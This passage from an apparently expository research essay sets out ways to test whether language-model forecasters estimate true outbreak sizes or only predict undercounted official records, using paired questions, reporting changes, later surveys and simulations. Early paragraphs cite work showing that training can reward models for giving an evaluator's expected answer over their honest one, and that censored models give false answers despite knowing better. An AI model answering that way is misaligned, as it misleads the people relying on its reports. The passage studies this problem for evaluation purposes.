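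Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, whether or not it is true. They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any model that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would err in other situations, training that judges only the model's behaviour may still produce a model that imitates the evaluator.

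A model can learn to predict the errors in an undercount. In the village with a 70 per cent chance of attack, the honest answer to "Will the group attack?" is Yes. But the database has only a 42 per cent chance of listing an attack, so a model graded against it scores best by answering No. If the question were whether the database will list an attack, No would be honest too. Real models don't perform optimally under all conditions, so the proof describes what this kind of training rewards, not what any current model does. It also does not rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings instead of judging only its answers.

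Some evidence shows that a model's usual answer can be false even when the model has learned the correct one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, and they were good at detecting which of their own answers were false. The correct answers were probably in the models' training text, but the true size of an outbreak may not appear in any text.

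### Paired questions

The simplest test is to ask for both numbers. A tester chooses several dozen combinations of disease, place and month for which a survey or other outside evidence will give an estimate of the true count. The model gets the same background information each time and answers three questions in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the next:

- How many cases will the ministry record?
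- How many people will catch the disease, whether or not anyone records them?
- What share of these infections will the ministry record?

In the measles province, the three kinds of model would answer the first two questions as follows. The blended model here starts from the correct figures and uses the weights Crane and colleagues found.

| Model | Recorded cases | People infected |
|---|---|---|
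| Record-only | 600 | 600 |
| Two-step | 600 | 1,000 |
| Blended | 738 | 837 |

Testing on one outbreak isn't enough, because a record-only model may have learned the common claim that official counts are too low. It could then multiply every recorded count by the same factor and be right by luck. The test therefore needs to cover diseases and places with very different ascertainment rates, including some with nearly complete records. A two-step model would raise the recorded count a lot where many cases are missed and hardly at all where the records are nearly complete.

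A model may also fail to discount a figure that it can recognise as unreliable. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a statistic with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the fault every time it reviewed the claim alone, but when it combined four conflicting sources into one estimate, impossible statistics swayed it about as much as valid ones. The third question helps to detect this failure. A model that estimates the ministry will record 60 per cent of infections but gives 600 for both counts isn't using its own estimate of the recording rate.

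A model tested on past outbreaks may remember the survey results from its training data, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in later quarters would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right 98 per cent of the time for quarters within the period its training data covered, and 40 per cent of the time for quarters after that. The test should therefore use outbreaks whose true size nobody had estimated when the model's training ended.

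Even then, the tester should compare the model with a simple rule that assumes poorer countries record fewer cases, rather than with random guessing. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models a date and asked whether economic growth in that quarter was above 2 per cent. Models trained only on earlier text could not have known the answers, but some still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, because strong growth was more common in some periods than others. A model could similarly look well informed about undercounts just by assuming that poorer countries record fewer cases.

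### Changes in reporting

Paired questions show what a model estimates the true count to be, but not whether it uses that estimate to predict the record. A tester can check this by changing how cases are reported while keeping the disease the same. Friedl and colleagues give a small example in which a model answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and is then told that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the model is scored against another station's readings, a capable model stops repeating the report and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

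For measles, the tester gives the model the ministry's past counts and one of two notices about next month. The first is that the ministry will close a laboratory and record 30 per cent of infections instead of 60. The second is that a vaccination campaign will halve infections while reporting stays the same. Both changes reduce the recorded count from 600 to 300, but only the campaign reduces infections. The table gives each model's answers for recorded cases and for people infected.

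| Model | Laboratory closes | Vaccination campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Record-only | 300 and 300 | 300 and 300 |
| Two-step | 300 and 1,000 | 300 and 500 |
| Blended | 541 and 714 | 369 and 418 |

The record-only row assumes that the model has learned from earlier notices of both kinds that counts fall after them. Otherwise, it will keep predicting 600 until the lower counts appear. A record-only model that has learned to divide every recorded count by 0.6 would give 500 infections in both versions, which is correct only for the campaign. The test therefore detects this shortcut, which could pass the paired questions if every source had the same ascertainment rate.

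A third notice should announce something irrelevant, such as the ministry moving to a new building. If the forecast also falls after that notice, the model is reacting to the presence of a notice rather than its content. The tester should also state how many people become infected in each version. Otherwise a careful model might expect the laboratory closure to increase infections, because undiagnosed people may not stay at home.

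Invented notices are easy to produce, but real changes in recording make a more convincing test. A tester could use the date when a health department restricts testing or a conflict database adds a new source. However, it is hard to prove that the disease or the violence itself stayed the same. Departments often restrict testing because a surge has overwhelmed their laboratories, so infections may be rising just as the ascertainment rate falls.

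A second signal that doesn't depend on testing can help show whether infections stayed steady when reporting changed. *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes* (2026) combines virus levels in wastewater with hospital admissions. It analyzes periods of broad and restricted testing under three assumptions: reported cases are always complete, complete only when testing is broad, or always too low. Someone evaluating a forecaster could use the same three assumptions and keep only the reporting changes for which all of them imply steady infections.

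The change can also be a switch from one way of measuring a behaviour to another. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which 12 per cent of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90 per cent did not. A tester could describe a similar place and ask the model what share of people each method would find not wearing masks. A record-only model trained on surveys would predict a low share for both. A two-step model would predict a low share for the survey and a high one for the observers, though a model might also give those answers because its training data covered the Kenyan study.

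### Later surveys

The tests so far show whether a model distinguishes the official count from the true count. To test how accurate its estimate of the true count is, someone has to measure that count, at least approximately. The tester finds surveys that researchers have already planned, such as antibody studies or household surveys of deaths. Before the results come out, the tester collects and timestamps two forecasts, one of the official count and one of the survey's estimate. Each forecast is then scored against the figure it was predicting.

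Under squared error, random errors in the survey don't change the models' expected order, but a bias can. In the measles province, the blended model estimates 837 infections and the two-step model estimates 1,000. The blended model would score better if the survey's count averaged below their midpoint of about 918, which would happen if it missed more than about 8 per cent of infections. The record-only model, at 600, would still come last unless the survey missed more than 20 per cent, in which case the two-step model would come last. This test can therefore identify a model that predicts only the record, but it is much less reliable for telling a blended model from a good two-step one. Comparing surveys that use different methods would help.

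Researchers are also more likely to survey a place where they suspect a large undercount. A model that inflated every official figure would then score well without accounting for why some records are worse than others. The tester should include surveys conducted on a fixed schedule and places where the official count is probably almost complete.

A model can be wrong without being dishonest in Friedl and colleagues' sense. A two-step model could keep infections and records strictly separate, report its best estimate of the outbreak and still be wrong. The survey measures the estimate's accuracy, not whether the model reports its best estimate. The test is also slow, because each survey settles only one or a few questions and may take months.

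### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, the tester knows the true count exactly and can decide how much of it the record misses. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that could support such a test. It runs a simulated world up to a certain point, and a language model forecasts what will happen next from a written report on the world's state. The program then replays the world from the same point, usually 1,000 times with different random numbers, to estimate the true probability of each outcome. Forecasters therefore get a score immediately, and the score doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky outcome.

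One of the benchmark's three simulators, Starsim, models how a disease spreads among individual people. Lee and colleagues used four regions of 5,000 people each. The reports gave the number of infections up to day 20, and the models forecast new infections by days 40 and 60, with and without a vaccination campaign. The reports contained true infection numbers, so the published benchmark doesn't test for an undercount.

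Whenever someone in the simulation becomes infected, the program enters the case in an official record with probability *a*. The report then contains only the recorded cases and the results of a simulated antibody survey. The model has to forecast both the recorded cases and the infections.

The most informative comparison uses two worlds with identical records. In world A, the disease has infected 1,000 of the 5,000 people, 100 of them are infectious now, and the record captures 60 per cent of infections. In world B, it has infected 2,000, 200 of them are infectious now, and the record captures 30 per cent. Both reports show 600 recorded cases, 60 of them still infectious. The reports differ only in the survey result, with about 20 per cent of people testing positive in A and about 40 per cent in B.

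Suppose an infectious person would infect 2.4 others on average if nobody were immune. In world A, 80 per cent of people can still catch the disease, so each of the 100 infectious people infects 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92 others on average. That causes 192 new infections, of which 60 per cent, or about 115, are recorded. In world B, only 60 per cent of people can still catch it, so each of the 200 infectious people infects 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 others. That causes 288 new infections, of which 30 per cent, or about 86, are recorded. World B therefore has 50 per cent more new infections than world A but about 25 per cent fewer recorded cases.

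| Model | World A: recorded cases | World A: infections | World B: recorded cases | World B: infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-only | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Two-step | 115 | 192 | 86 | 288 |
| Blended | 142 | 161 | 156 | 206 |

The record-only model gives the same answers for both worlds because its only input, the record, is the same in both. The two-step model predicts fewer recorded cases in B, and the blended model wrongly predicts more. Questions about the record alone can distinguish the three models in this set-up because a model can use the survey to work out how many people are already immune.

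A model could also fail because it is bad at forecasting epidemics. In Lee and colleagues' test without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations that used only the report. The tester should therefore also test the model on the same worlds with complete records. If it does well with complete records and badly with incomplete ones, the undercount is probably the cause.

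Incomplete records also make a perfect score unattainable. The replays start from the full state of the simulated world, but the model is given only a report, and an undercount leaves even more out of that report. A fairer standard would come from running thousands of simulations with different settings and keeping those that match the report. The way those simulations continue shows how well anyone could forecast from that report.

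The report should offer the survey as a clue rather than state that the record captures 60 per cent of infections, because a model given that figure could pass just by dividing the recorded count by 0.6. The tester could also add details about clinics and testing rules. Creating new worlds for each test would make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

A model that passes in simulation could still fail on real diseases. Lee and colleagues found one error that carried over from simulation to real data. Models gave each outcome a 25 per cent chance of exceeding a certain value, but outcomes exceeded that value 56 per cent of the time in long-range forecasts for a simulated strategy game and 82 per cent of the time in 20-week forecasts for historical US measles data. But the measles data are reported cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model's skill at estimating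 unrecorded infections would carry over too.
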